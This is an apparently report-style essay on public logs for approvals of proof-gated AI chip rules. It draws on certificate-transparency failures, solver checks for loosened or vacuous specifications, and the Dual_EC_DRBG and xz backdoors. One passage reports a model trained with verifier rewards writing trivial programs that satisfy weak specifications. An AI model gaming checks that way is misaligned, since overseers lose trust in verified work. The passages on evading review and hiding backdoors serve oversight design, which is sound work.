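In late June 2021, one bit changed in the hash of entry 65,562,066 of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, probably because of faulty hardware or a cosmic ray. The log then signed a checkpoint that included the damaged hash. Cert Spotter, a monitoring program, rebuilt the tree from the certificates it had downloaded, got a different root and raised an alert. Andrew Ayer, who runs Cert Spotter, confirmed the one-bit error by flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn until the result fitted the log's tree.

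DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have needed either a certificate that matched the damaged hash, which nobody knows how to make, or a second checkpoint for the same number of entries, which is what an operator running a split view would sign. DigiCert closed the log to new entries, and browser makers moved to retire it. An approval log is small enough that its operator could rebuild the whole tree before signing each checkpoint, which should catch this kind of error.

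Another DigiCert log, CT2, failed because of a break-in. On 2 May 2020, an attacker used a newly disclosed flaw in Salt, a program for managing groups of servers, to get into the log's control server, which was exposed to the internet. The next day, DigiCert's Rowley (2020) announced in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that the attacker could have taken the log's signing key. DigiCert could not rule this out, though Rowley doubted it because the intruder was openly running other services on the machines and did not seem to realise the key was within reach.

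### What retiring a log means

Chrome retired CT2 even though nobody had shown that the attacker misused the key. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome treats nearly every incident as intentional because it cannot tell intentional misbehaviour from accidental.

When a log is retired, the promises it signed before a cut-off date still count towards the number each certificate needs, but at least one promise must come from a log that is still approved. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two promises for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for one that lasts longer, and they must come from at least two operators. A certificate can therefore keep working when one of its logs fails. Every certificate that relied on CT2 had a promise from another approved log, so none stopped working. Removing CT2 from Chrome's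 list completely would have broken millions of them. Google uses complete removal, called rejection, mainly for logs whose certificates have all expired and for applicants that fail their initial trial.

This leniency lets someone with a retired log's key sign a promise, date it before the cut-off, and have browsers count it. They then need only one approved log to collude with them instead of two. agwa.name argues that this is acceptable because the minimum number of promises exists to stop careless certificate authorities from relying on a single log.

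### Overloaded logs

In March 2025, three DigiCert logs failed within weeks of each other. New entries were arriving at more than twice the earlier rate, and the databases were too small. The database for one log, Nessie 2025, was set up for 10,000 disk operations a second but needed at least 20,000.

*DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), which the company posted to a public mailing list, is unusually frank. Performance began to slip on 3 March, but DigiCert had set its alert thresholds too high to detect the decline. Google emailed about missed merge deadlines on 17 March, and the next day DigiCert's engineers reported that they could see no major problem. Alerts about Nessie began arriving on 20 March, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and confusion over whose job it was to respond. By then some entries were days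 late, and some of Nessie's entries seemed to be missing.

Chrome retired the other two logs, Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1, because Google's samples of promises from Chrome users still contained many that the logs had not kept, according to DeBlasio (2025), in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*. By then, both logs had stopped accepting public certificates and appeared to be responding normally again. Detection is sometimes much slower. Misbehaviour by a log run by the certificate authority WoSign was discovered a year after the log signed the promise in question, according to Sachde (2024), in *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing*.

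A fourth DigiCert log, Yeti 2025, struggled because too many people were reading it. Westerbaan (2025), in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025*, reported that he could download about 70 entries a second, when keeping up required about 120, and that he had a backlog of 100 million. On 29 April, DigiCert stopped accepting certificates to avoid missing the log's merge deadline. In the thread *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*, started by Blevins (2025), DigiCert's engineers explained that the log could catch up only when they also stopped people from reading it. They added 12 servers and reopened the log on 2 May. In July it suffered errors that DigiCert could not repair, and Chrome retired it (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

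Nessie and Yeti ran on DigiCert's own software, while Wyvern and Sphinx ran on Google's. Using two programs didn't help much, because DigiCert operated all four logs and had underestimated their growth.

The Tuscolo log, which replies only after adding an entry, broke no promises during a similar surge in August 2026. The extra traffic came from someone known for copying certificates from one log to another. Tuscolo checks each submission against a database of earlier ones to avoid duplicates. That database had grown to 22 gigabytes, but the program set aside only 2 megabytes of memory for searching it. As the searches slowed down, the part of the program that builds the tree had to wait for them, sometimes for 30 seconds, and submitters waited up to 80 seconds for a reply.

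An automatic alarm went off within minutes of the first slowdown. Valsorda admits he missed the wireless charger when he put his phone down at bedtime, so the phone was dead and a colleague had to handle the problem alone. The log recovered as soon as the colleague blocked the copier's addresses. The next day the copier came back with new addresses and submitted about 225 certificates a second, but by then the repaired log was running faster than before the incident.

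### Errors in copying dates and lists

In July 2024, DigiCert told Apple and Google that two of its logs for 2026 would accept certificates expiring before 1 July 2026, but it had set the limit to 7 July. Nobody noticed for almost a year, until GoDaddy, a large certificate authority, began submitting certificates that expired between those two dates.

Safari, unlike Chrome, checks each log's published range of expiry dates, so it rejected the logs' promises for these certificates. In *GoDaddy Issues Thousands of Certificates That Don't Work in Safari (again)*, Ayer counts 5,070 affected submissions to one log and nine to the other, all on 30 May 2025. Cert Spotter raised a warning just after midnight. DigiCert first offered to correct the published lists. After Ayer pointed out the problem with Safari, the company instead changed the logs' settings that evening.

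GoDaddy had also made a mistake. In *GoDaddy*, an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, company employee sdeitte traced it to a bug from May 2020. GoDaddy's software ranked logs by priority, and a high priority could override a log's date range. Other logs had always rejected the misdirected certificates, so the bug went unnoticed for five years. Mozilla closed the report without finding a violation because no rule required GoDaddy to choose the right log.

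A certificate could last up to 398 days, so logs for certificates expiring in early 2027 had to be ready by 29 November 2025. Google's new logs joined Chrome's list 40 days late because someone had set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one. DigiCert's new logs were missing from Apple's list, and Ayer could not find out why.

According to agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025), 16 certificate authorities relied on logs that were not ready and issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Plenty of other logs were ready, and the published lists showed which. The problem came to light when Arabella Barks posted one faulty certificate to a mailing list and Ayer searched his company's 51-terabyte copy of the logs for more. A week after his first public warning, only five of the 16 had fixed their systems.

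Two authorities also corrupted the promises they received from static logs. These promises contain the entry's number in a field that older logs left empty. Cybertrust Japan deleted the number, and NAVER copied it in the wrong encoding. Each change invalidated the log's signature. Checking the signatures before issuing the certificates would almost certainly have caught both errors. Approvers of AI chips could avoid similar errors by testing every approval and its proof of logging on a real chip before sending them to the fleet.

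### Why Let's Encrypt closed its older logs

Let's Encrypt decided to shut down its logs of the original design on 28 February 2026 because they were expensive, were often overloaded and risked missing a merge deadline. They were also reaching the limits of ordinary databases, and one test log failed when it hit a 16-terabyte cap. Aas adds that high costs had significantly limited how many organisations were willing to run a log.

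Static logs should make it easier for new operators to join. *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that the Tuscolo log needs only two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory and 260 gigabytes of fast storage. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (Let's Encrypt, 2025) suggests that one operator could now run several separate logs for reliability. Separate logs would protect against a corrupted database but, judging by DigiCert's experience, would protect less against bad management.

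### Few operators, and fewer gatekeepers

ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* counts 84 active logs. But Treitz found that Chrome and Firefox trust only seven operators and Safari eight. Since a certificate needs promises from two operators, an attacker has 21 possible pairs to choose from among seven.

Sachde points out that adding operators would make collusion easier. If each operator independently has a 2% chance of being willing to cheat, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.8% with seven operators and 3.1% with 14. Adding operators makes certificates less likely to stop working, but it also makes a false certificate easier to hide unless browsers require more promises.

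Certificate authorities spread their certificates unevenly among the operators. According to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, in April 2026 Let's Encrypt was the only one that appeared to share its certificates equally among the available logs. Most others favoured Google, DigiCert and Sectigo:

| Certificate authority | Logs it mainly used in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| DigiCert | Google's and its own |
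| Sectigo | Google's and its own |
| GoDaddy | Google's, DigiCert's and Cloudflare's |

Chrome requires promises to log a certificate from two different log operators, but one of them can be the authority that issued the certificate. DigiCert and Sectigo each get one of their two promises from their own logs. If either company turned dishonest, it would need only one outside operator to collude with it.

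Google's logs are popular partly because Chrome used to require every certificate to have a promise from one of them. Hardenize welcomed the end of that rule in *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy* because Google's logs were no longer a single point of failure, at least in theory. Four years later, Google's own certificate authority was still using submission software written for the old rule.

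Browser makers decide which logs their browsers accept. Wilson's *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* tells operators who want Firefox to recognise their logs to apply to Google, although Mozilla can still disqualify logs on its own. Chrome reserves the right to remove any log at any time, for any reason. Google also runs some of the largest logs, so it supervises its own logs as well as its competitors'.

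New log operators must declare that they are independent of all existing ones. Google then uses its own certificates to test each log, and keeps testing it for as long as it runs. DeBlasio told DigiCert in 2025 that testing a new log and adding it to browsers takes around 100 days.

Even a planned closure can cause problems. In January 2026, Geomys took its Tuscolo2025h2 log offline after the last certificate in it had expired, but Chrome still listed the log as usable. Ayer objected that new monitors could no longer confirm that the log held no valid certificates, and that false alarms would teach people to ignore real ones. Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, agreed to make the log readable again. Chrome's staff said they were still changing each log's status by hand and were working on automating it.

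### What an approval log needs from its operator

The example fleet's log would gain about one new approval a week. Cloudflare says one of its logs grows by about 610,000 entries an hour, which is as many in a third of a second as the fleet's log would gain in a year. Almost any organisation could afford the equipment for such a small log, and a few hours of downtime would hardly matter. The fleet can therefore choose its operator for independence and longevity rather than speed.

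The operator should not be an approver, a chip maker or an owner of the chips, and it should not run any of the seven witnesses. A split view requires a dishonest operator and three dishonest witnesses, so an operator that ran one witness would need to recruit only two more.

Funding also affects an operator's independence. If the approvers paid the operator year by year, they could threaten to stop paying when it published something embarrassing. A levy of $1 a year on each accelerator would raise $100,000 a year, which could fund five-year contracts. Most of the money should go to staff, since DigiCert's unanswered alerts and Valsorda's dead phone were both staffing failures.

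Sachde suggests limiting what an operator can do with its own key by having a cloud company hold the key and let only one published version of the log software use it. The operator could then misuse the key only with help from the cloud company or the maker of its processors. But an operator could still get the approved software to sign a promise to add an entry, then restore an older copy of the database without that entry. The fleet's chips already have better protection against this because they require inclusion proofs and five cosignatures.

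### If the only log halts for more than 90 days

If the fleet's only log halts permanently, owners can still install the latest approval on every chip because its proof of logging works offline. That approval is at most a week old, so the fleet keeps running until it expires 83 to 90 days after the halt. Until then, the approvers cannot repair the checker, change a rule or revoke anything. After that, all 100,000 accelerators lock or fall back to a restrictive baseline, losing up to 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day.

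A replacement log that went through a 100-day trial like Chrome's would arrive 10 to 17 days too late, after the fleet had lost 24 to 41 million accelerator-hours. The chips would also reject it, because a change to their list of trusted logs has to appear in the old log. Somebody would have to visit every data centre to reset the chips.

Putting a spare log on the chips' list from the start is much safer than letting chips accept unlogged approvals during an outage. Accepting unlogged approvals would give anyone who wanted a covert approval a reason to disable the log. The spare should have a different operator, in a different country, with different software and funding.

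Chips should accept an approval that appears in either of the two logs. If each log had an independent 1% chance of a long halt in any year, the chance of both halting would be 0.01%. If chips required both logs, as browsers require two promises, a halt in either would block new approvals, and the chance of that would be about 2%. Requiring both would add little security because the witnesses already guard against split views. Accepting either log means monitors would have to read both, but that is easy with 50 approvals a year.

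The fleet should agree on the rules for a switch in advance. They might be:

1. If the main log publishes no checkpoint for seven days, or someone proves that it signed two histories, the approvers start using the spare.
2. The witnesses publish the old log's last checkpoint and stop cosigning for it.
3. The spare records that checkpoint, so that everyone knows where the old log ended.
4. Within 60 days, the approvers name a new spare, with the consent of five witnesses.

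The second rule prevents the old log from being used again after monitors have stopped reading it. Once three of the seven witnesses refuse to cosign, no chip will accept a new entry from that log, even if the chip has no network connection and an outdated list. Browsers have no equivalent and need a new list to stop accepting a log. The 60-day limit leaves time to recover from a second failure. If the spare halted just after taking over, the chips would still have most of their 90 days left, and the new spare would be ready before their approvals ran out, provided that the approvers had already recorded its keys in a working log. The approvers should therefore log the new spare's keys as soon as they have chosen it.

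## Recognising a harmful approval in a public log

A new record appears in the example fleet's log about once a week. Readers have to ask whether the approvers authorised it and, if so, whether it will do harm.

The approvers can compare the log with their own lists of what they signed to determine whether each approval was authorised. Their staff can do this without knowing anything about AI or logic, and with 50 approvals a year the work takes a few minutes a week.

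A record that matches the lists may still come from coerced or colluding approvers, or from an insider who swapped the specification. Someone therefore has to work out what the record permits and whether that is acceptable, and nobody has a ready way to do this.

### Loosened rules and tightened rules

A harmful approval can loosen a rule so that chips run something dangerous, or tighten one so that a rival's chips stop working. Either kind can look like routine maintenance. For example, a rule that chips with 96 gigabytes of memory must pause for 50 minutes every hour sounds like a precaution against overheating. But if only one country bought that model, the rule cuts the computing time of that country's chips by five-sixths and affects no one else.

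Owners harmed by a tightened rule will probably read it closely. Others must check loosened rules, and rival states are probably the best readers for this because they have both experts and a motive to object.

A specification can also be too loose in one respect and too strict in another. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a small program that swaps capital and lowercase letters and leaves other characters unchanged. An AI-written specification for it passed verification, but it required only that a lowercase letter become a capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would have complied. It also excluded inputs such as "+", which the program handles correctly.

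### Asking a solver what changed

A *solver* is a program that takes a set of conditions and either finds values that meet them all or proves that there are none. Readers can use one to compare an old rule with a new one. Suppose the approvers add an exception to the fleet's compute limit:

```
old rule    operations ≤ 10²⁶
new rule    operations ≤ 10²⁶  or  tag = maintenance
```

If the new rule implies the old one, every job that the new rule allows was already allowed. To test this, a reader asks the solver for a job that the new rule allows and the old rule forbids:

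```
(operations ≤ 10²⁶  or  tag = maintenance)  and  operations > 10²⁶
```

The solver splits the "or" into two cases. In one, the job has at most 10²⁶ operations and also more than 10²⁶, which is impossible. In the other, the job has the maintenance tag and more than 10²⁶ operations, which is possible, so the solver returns an example:

```
operations = 10²⁷, tag = maintenance
```

This job shows that the new rule does not imply the old one. Any number above 10²⁶ would work equally well. It also matters who sets the tag, because if the chip's owner does, the exception allows any job of any size.

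The reader then runs the test in the other direction, looking for a job that the old rule allowed and the new one forbids. There is none here, so the change only loosens the rule. The two tests together sort every change into one of four kinds:

| Does the new rule allow anything extra? | Does it forbid anything extra? | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Wording only |
| Yes | No | Loosened |
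| No | Yes | Tightened |
| Yes | Yes | Loosened in some cases and tightened in others |

Amazon offers its cloud customers a similar check of whether an edited access policy grants any access that the old one did not. A solver can easily handle simple limits and tags, but it may run out of time on rules about how a program behaves. Readers of the log should treat a missing answer as a warning.

Chips could enforce one direction of the test themselves. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. Owners would not have to fear that a later update would cripple their chips, but the approvers could not add restrictions when new evidence of danger appeared. For most fleets, it would be better to use the test to decide which approvals need the closest reading.

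### What the comparison misses

The solver flags honest relaxations as well as harmful ones. If the approvers double the compute limit after a careful safety study, it returns a job of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, just as it would if someone had bribed them. People have to decide whether each change it flags is acceptable.

Comparing the two rules with a solver also misses changes to the definitions. Suppose the rule still reads "operations ≤ 10²⁶", but the definitions file now counts operations on each chip instead of across the whole job. A job on 2,000 chips could then use 2 × 10²⁹ operations. If the reader compares only the rules, the solver treats "operations" as the same quantity in both and reports no difference. To catch the change, the reader has to insert each version's definitions into its rule before running the test. Even that fails if a definition depends on something outside the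 mathematics, such as what an engineer considers maintenance.

A flaw already in the old rule also passes. If the first specification let owners avoid the limit by splitting one large job into ten small ones, every later version could contain the same loophole and the solver would report nothing new. The first specification therefore needs the most thorough review.

Small steps can also add up. Ten increases of 26% each would raise the limit about tenfold, although none would look dramatic. Readers should therefore compare each new specification with last year's as well as last week's.

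### Rules that forbid nothing

A *vacuous* specification looks like a restriction but restricts nothing. The plain statement "true" is the obvious example, and most readers would notice it. A subtler one might be the following rule, written for the proof assistant Lean using its natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on):

```
limit − used ≥ 0
```

It appears to require that a job stay within its limit. But natural numbers in Lean cannot be negative, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If a job uses 10²⁷ operations against a limit of 10²⁶, the limit minus the usage is also 0, and the job passes, as does every other job.

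This hazard is common in practice. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on five collections of formal mathematics problems, including 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 796 were about subtraction of this kind. For 398 of the 4,833 warnings, the software could prove an error, such as a false statement or one that assumed its own answer.

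Contradictory conditions have the same effect. One of the problems concerned only sequences that do not repeat after any number of steps below *N*. Every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence met the condition and the statement was easy to "prove".

A rule can also omit something its readers take for granted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list complies. Similarly, a chip rule requiring every operation in a job's report to be on a permitted list would accept a job with an empty report.

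AI systems that write programs for proof-gated chips are likely to find such gaps even without looking for them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model received a reward whenever a verifier accepted its code. It soon produced very short programs that met weak specifications without doing the intended task.

Readers can catch the extreme cases by using a solver to find one job that the rule refuses and one that it allows. If the rule refuses no jobs, it is vacuous. If it allows none, it would shut down the fleet, yet it would pass the test for loosening because it permits nothing new. Amster and colleagues took a similar precaution when using a verifier to check that rewritten specifications meant the same as the originals. They discarded any rewrite whose guarantee the verifier could also prove false, since the match would then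 be meaningless.

### Dual_EC_DRBG, a suspected weakness in plain sight

In 2006, the US standards agency NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on. It uses two fixed public values, P and Q, which the standard did not adequately explain. Here is a simplified version that uses remainders after division by 23:

```
public values                           Q = 5, P = 10
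secret state of the generator           7
output, Q to the power of the state     5⁷, so 17
next state, P to the power of the state 10⁷, so 14
```

The next state should be impossible to predict from the output. But P is the cube of Q, since 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. Anyone who knows this can cube the output, 17, to get the next state, 14, and then predict everything the generator will produce. The real method uses points on an elliptic curve, where nobody can feasibly work out such a relationship from the two values alone, but whoever chose the values could have built one in.

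Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out publicly in 2007. They showed that a backdoor was possible but could not show that anyone held the secret number. NIST did not advise people to stop using the method until September 2013, after press reports on leaked National Security Agency (NSA) documents. Suspicion still falls on the NSA, but nobody has publicly produced the number.

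A transparency log would not have helped, because the standard was already public. Experts found the problem within about a year, but their warning had little effect for another six years. An approval log for AI chips would need someone with the authority to act on a well-founded suspicion, since there may never be proof.

Unexplained numbers can have a legitimate purpose. DES, an older encryption standard, also contained tables that its designers would not fully explain, and people suspected the NSA of weakening them. Researchers later found that the tables protected against a kind of attack that was not publicly known when DES was designed.

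### The xz backdoor

xz Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux. In February 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. On affected systems, the holder of one private key could have run commands through the remote login program. Jia Tan had contributed useful work for more than two years and had gradually taken over duties from an unpaid volunteer.

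The malicious program was inside files that looked like damaged test data. The instruction that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the online source code, where most people would look. Several Linux projects included the package in their test versions without noticing anything wrong.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after its release. He found it while investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual, not while reviewing xz. If the backdoor had been a little faster, it might well have reached millions of servers.

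A backdoor could be hidden in a similar way in the fleet's records, because record 212 lists 2,140 invalid proofs as test data and few people would open those files. The build recipe should therefore have no access to them. Reviewers should also read the exact files whose hashes are in the record, not a copy from a developer's website. Rebuilding the program would not be enough by itself, because anyone who rebuilt xz from the packaged release would have reproduced the backdoor.

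### Written reasons

Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international review of chip designs should require a justification for every design choice. If nobody can justify a choice over the alternatives, it may have been made for an ulterior motive. Similarly, each approval record could link to a statement of what the change is for and why the approvers chose that wording. Any unexplained constant would need a derivation that others can repeat, such as the hash of a published sentence. If NIST had required such a derivation for P and Q, Shumow and Ferguson would have had little reason for concern.

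Colluding approvers can write a plausible reason for almost anything. To justify the maintenance exception, they could write "Engineers need large jobs to test repaired clusters." But readers can compare that specific reason with the rule, which doesn't limit the size of jobs or require that a repair took place.

Reviewers who read the approvers' explanation first will tend to read the specification as matching it. Amster and colleagues avoid this by having one AI model translate a specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement. Another model then compares the translation with that requirement. Human reviewers could divide the work in the same way. For the new compute rule, the blind translation would be "A job of any size may run if it has the maintenance tag", which is harder to approve by accident.

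### Independent proofs and second specifications

Outsiders can rerun any proof that the approvers publish, ideally with a checker that a different team wrote. This would expose a false proof or a faulty checker, but it cannot reveal that the approvers proved the wrong thing.

A more demanding method is to have another team write the specification again from the written reasons, then use a solver to check whether the two versions agree. If they don't, the solver produces an example job on which they differ, so the teams can discuss a concrete case. If the teams misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the versions will match but be wrong.

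The second team should not start from the approvers' programs. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a written requirement and a program that might be faulty, and asked for a specification. Some specifications copied the program's error and others were too weak to detect it, so faulty programs passed verification. More elaborate prompts did not fully solve the problem.

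### Suites of known bad jobs

Reviewers can also keep a list of jobs with agreed answers and try them on every new specification. This example uses v14, the specification in record 212, and a v15 that contains the maintenance exception:

| Test job | Should it run? | v14 | v15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations, tagged research | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10²⁷ operations, tagged research | No | Refused | Refused |
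| 10²⁷ operations, tagged maintenance | No | Refused | **Allowed** |
| 10²⁵ operations, on a 96-gigabyte chip | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |

The list of test jobs needs to include jobs that should run as well as jobs that should not. Without jobs that should run, the tests would not catch a rule that disables a rival's chips. Every flaw that anyone discovers is added to the list as a new test.

The quality of the tests matters a great deal. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, using the site's official tests and "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that had passed all the official tests, and measured success kept falling as the number and variety of tests grew. A short list of obvious bad jobs would therefore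 give the fleet's owners false confidence, and even a long list would cover only the kinds of misuse that someone has thought of.

### Paying people to look

The xz project depended on volunteers, and an approval log could easily end up with no serious readers. Paying two reviewers $5,000 each for every approval would cost the example fleet $500,000 a year, or $5 per accelerator. Like the log's operator, the reviewers should be paid from a levy on chip owners, not by the approvers.

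Paid reviewers can also become careless if they find nothing for years. To test them, an outside body could occasionally plant a flaw in a draft that the approvers have not yet signed, so no chip would accept it. If reviewers found 12 of 15 planted flaws, they would probably be missing about a fifth of similar real ones. They might do worse against a flaw that a skilled attacker had spent months designing.

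A bounty would extend the search to people nobody had thought to hire. The fleet's operator could pay $50,000 for any job that a specification allows but its written purpose forbids. Such a counterexample is easy to verify, so there should be few disputes about technical flaws. The bounty would not outbid a determined buyer, though, because running 2,000 accelerators for 90 days under a covertly loosened rule provides 4.3 million accelerator-hours, worth about $8.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Bounties therefore work best on people who are unlikely to sell what they find.

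### How well AI systems find the errors

The best AI systems now catch mistakes that experts miss. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing formal versions of the main theorems from 50 recent papers. Experienced mathematicians on the team reviewed every statement by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked a condition, usually a trivial one, and was false as written. Nobody had found another mistake in the formal versions by early October, about six weeks after their release.

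The models in that audit had instructions to try special cases and to look for an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof, either of which would suggest a faulty statement. These instructions would adapt well to approvals. A model reviewing an approval could look for the easiest way to run a forbidden job.

Asking a model directly whether a specification matches its description is less reliable than blind translation. Amster and colleagues scored models by averaging the share of sound specifications they accepted and the share of faulty ones they rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% to 84% when asked directly, depending on the formal language, and blind translation raised this to between 88% and 93%. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91% to 95% when asked directly, and a version of the two-step method added at most four points.

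Running a specification on test cases finds errors that reading it does not. Agarwal and colleagues report that an AI judge missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a two-stage review that began with an AI model missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed. A majority of the human reviewers also accepted at least three statements that Lean showed to be wrong.

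AI reviewers also raise many false alarms. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) concludes that models are useful for screening specifications but not for making the final decision. False alarms are a minor problem for the example fleet, because even if a model wrongly objected to one in five honest approvals, people would have only about ten extra warnings a year to investigate.

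Deliberate deception is a greater concern. The errors in these studies were mostly honest mistakes or mechanical edits, but a dishonest approver could test drafts on the same public models that reviewers use until a draft passed. Reviewers should therefore use several models and keep some of their tests and prompts private. They should also run new models on old approvals, which might expose flaws that earlier models missed.

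### The sceptics' case

All these methods compare a specification with what somebody intended. Sceptics doubt that a formal safety specification can capture what matters.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could show that certain bugs would not make the program fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

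Harm to people is even harder to formalise. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA to require a proof of safety. Dickson replies that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes a related argument about proposals to prove AI systems safe in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Such proofs depend on a model of the world and a safety specification. Developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality, so the proof only moves the problem. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

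One commenter on Dickson's essay objects that it attacks the most ambitious proposals and neglects narrower ones, such as a DNA machine that cannot make listed pathogens or a chip that works only in one place. The objection is fair, and rules for AI chips can be narrow in this way. A chip can count operations, so people can precisely state and check a rule such as "at most 10²⁶ operations".

The sceptics are right, however, that such a rule is only a stand-in for safety. The number of operations matters because large training runs tend to produce more capable AI systems. Aarne and Petrie note that better algorithms could eventually make runs below a fixed limit dangerous too. The approvers could then renew the same rule every 90 days, and a solver would correctly show no change, even as the rule protected people less each year.

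## How long misuse goes unnoticed, and what a waiting period changes

Reviewers who find a flaw in an approval can prevent harm only if chips have not started to rely on it. The time between signing a bad entry and getting devices to refuse it has four parts:

1. **Publication**, until the entry appears in the log.
2. **Reading**, until a monitor next downloads the new entries.
3. **Recognition**, until someone realises that the entry is bad.
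4. **Response**, until devices stop accepting it.

On the web, a static log publishes a new entry in about a second, while an older log can take up to its merge delay, conventionally 24 hours. Monitors that keep up read the entry soon afterwards, but they can fall far behind. In 2025, one reader's backlog at DigiCert's Yeti log would have taken more than 16 days to download. A site's owner who receives an alert can recognise a false certificate in moments. The response takes hours to reach the main browsers and may never reach some older devices. The total time varied widely in three recent cases.

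### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at the address 1.1.1.1 to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for this address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it issued them for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong address.

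Fina submitted the certificates to public logs, but more than 18 months passed between the first certificate and the first public complaint. Events then moved faster:

| Time in September 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1st, 05:23 | Someone posts about the certificates on the forum Hacker News |
| 2nd, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report and misjudges it |
| 3rd, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives a second report and misjudges that too |
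| 3rd, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team sees a message on a public mailing list |
| 3rd, 12:16 | Cloudflare alerts Fina and Microsoft |
| 3rd, 21:27 | Microsoft says it is blocking the certificates |
| 4th, 06:33 | Fina revokes the last of them |

The first block came ten and a half hours after the right people had read the message. Misjudged reports had already added 30 hours, but most of the delay was the time it took for someone to notice the certificates in the logs. Cloudflare operates certificate logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, yet it missed the ones for its own IP address because its system did not raise alerts for certificates that named IP addresses. Its filters were also too weak for the number of certificates it receives, and it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because of the noise. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates before September,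 some within minutes, and Cloudflare had not noticed those either.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 securely does not require certificates to be in a log.

The example fleet's approvers would have only 50 records a year to read, but they could make the same mistake with an unusual record. A program that alerts them to new specifications might ignore a change of keys.

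### Hijacks of three country domains

In late September 2026, attackers compromised the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). Certificate authorities consult a domain's records to check that an applicant controls the domain. The attackers altered those records, passed the checks and obtained certificates for several Google domains and other organisations' domains. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) finds no fault with the certificate authorities.

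Google did not say how many unauthorized certificates there were in total. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that the news site iTnews identified 32 by comparing public logs with Chrome's blocklist. Authorities issued most of the certificates in each attack within about 90 minutes.

The German newsletter Domain Brief, in *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*, used the logs to date the ones that Let's Encrypt had issued for Google's domains:

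| Domains | Issued | Revoked | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 22 September | 26 September | 4 |
| .sl | 25 September | 1 October | 6 |
| .as | 27 September | 1 October | 4 |

In this case, the logs were most useful for finding other victims. After blocking the certificates for its own domains, Google searched the logs and found more that affected several leading brands. It blocked those in Chrome too, but warned that it might have missed some and that its blocks do not reliably protect people who use other software (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates*). Google also advises owners to monitor all their domains, including ones they have parked and forgotten.

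### eMudhra's guessable keys

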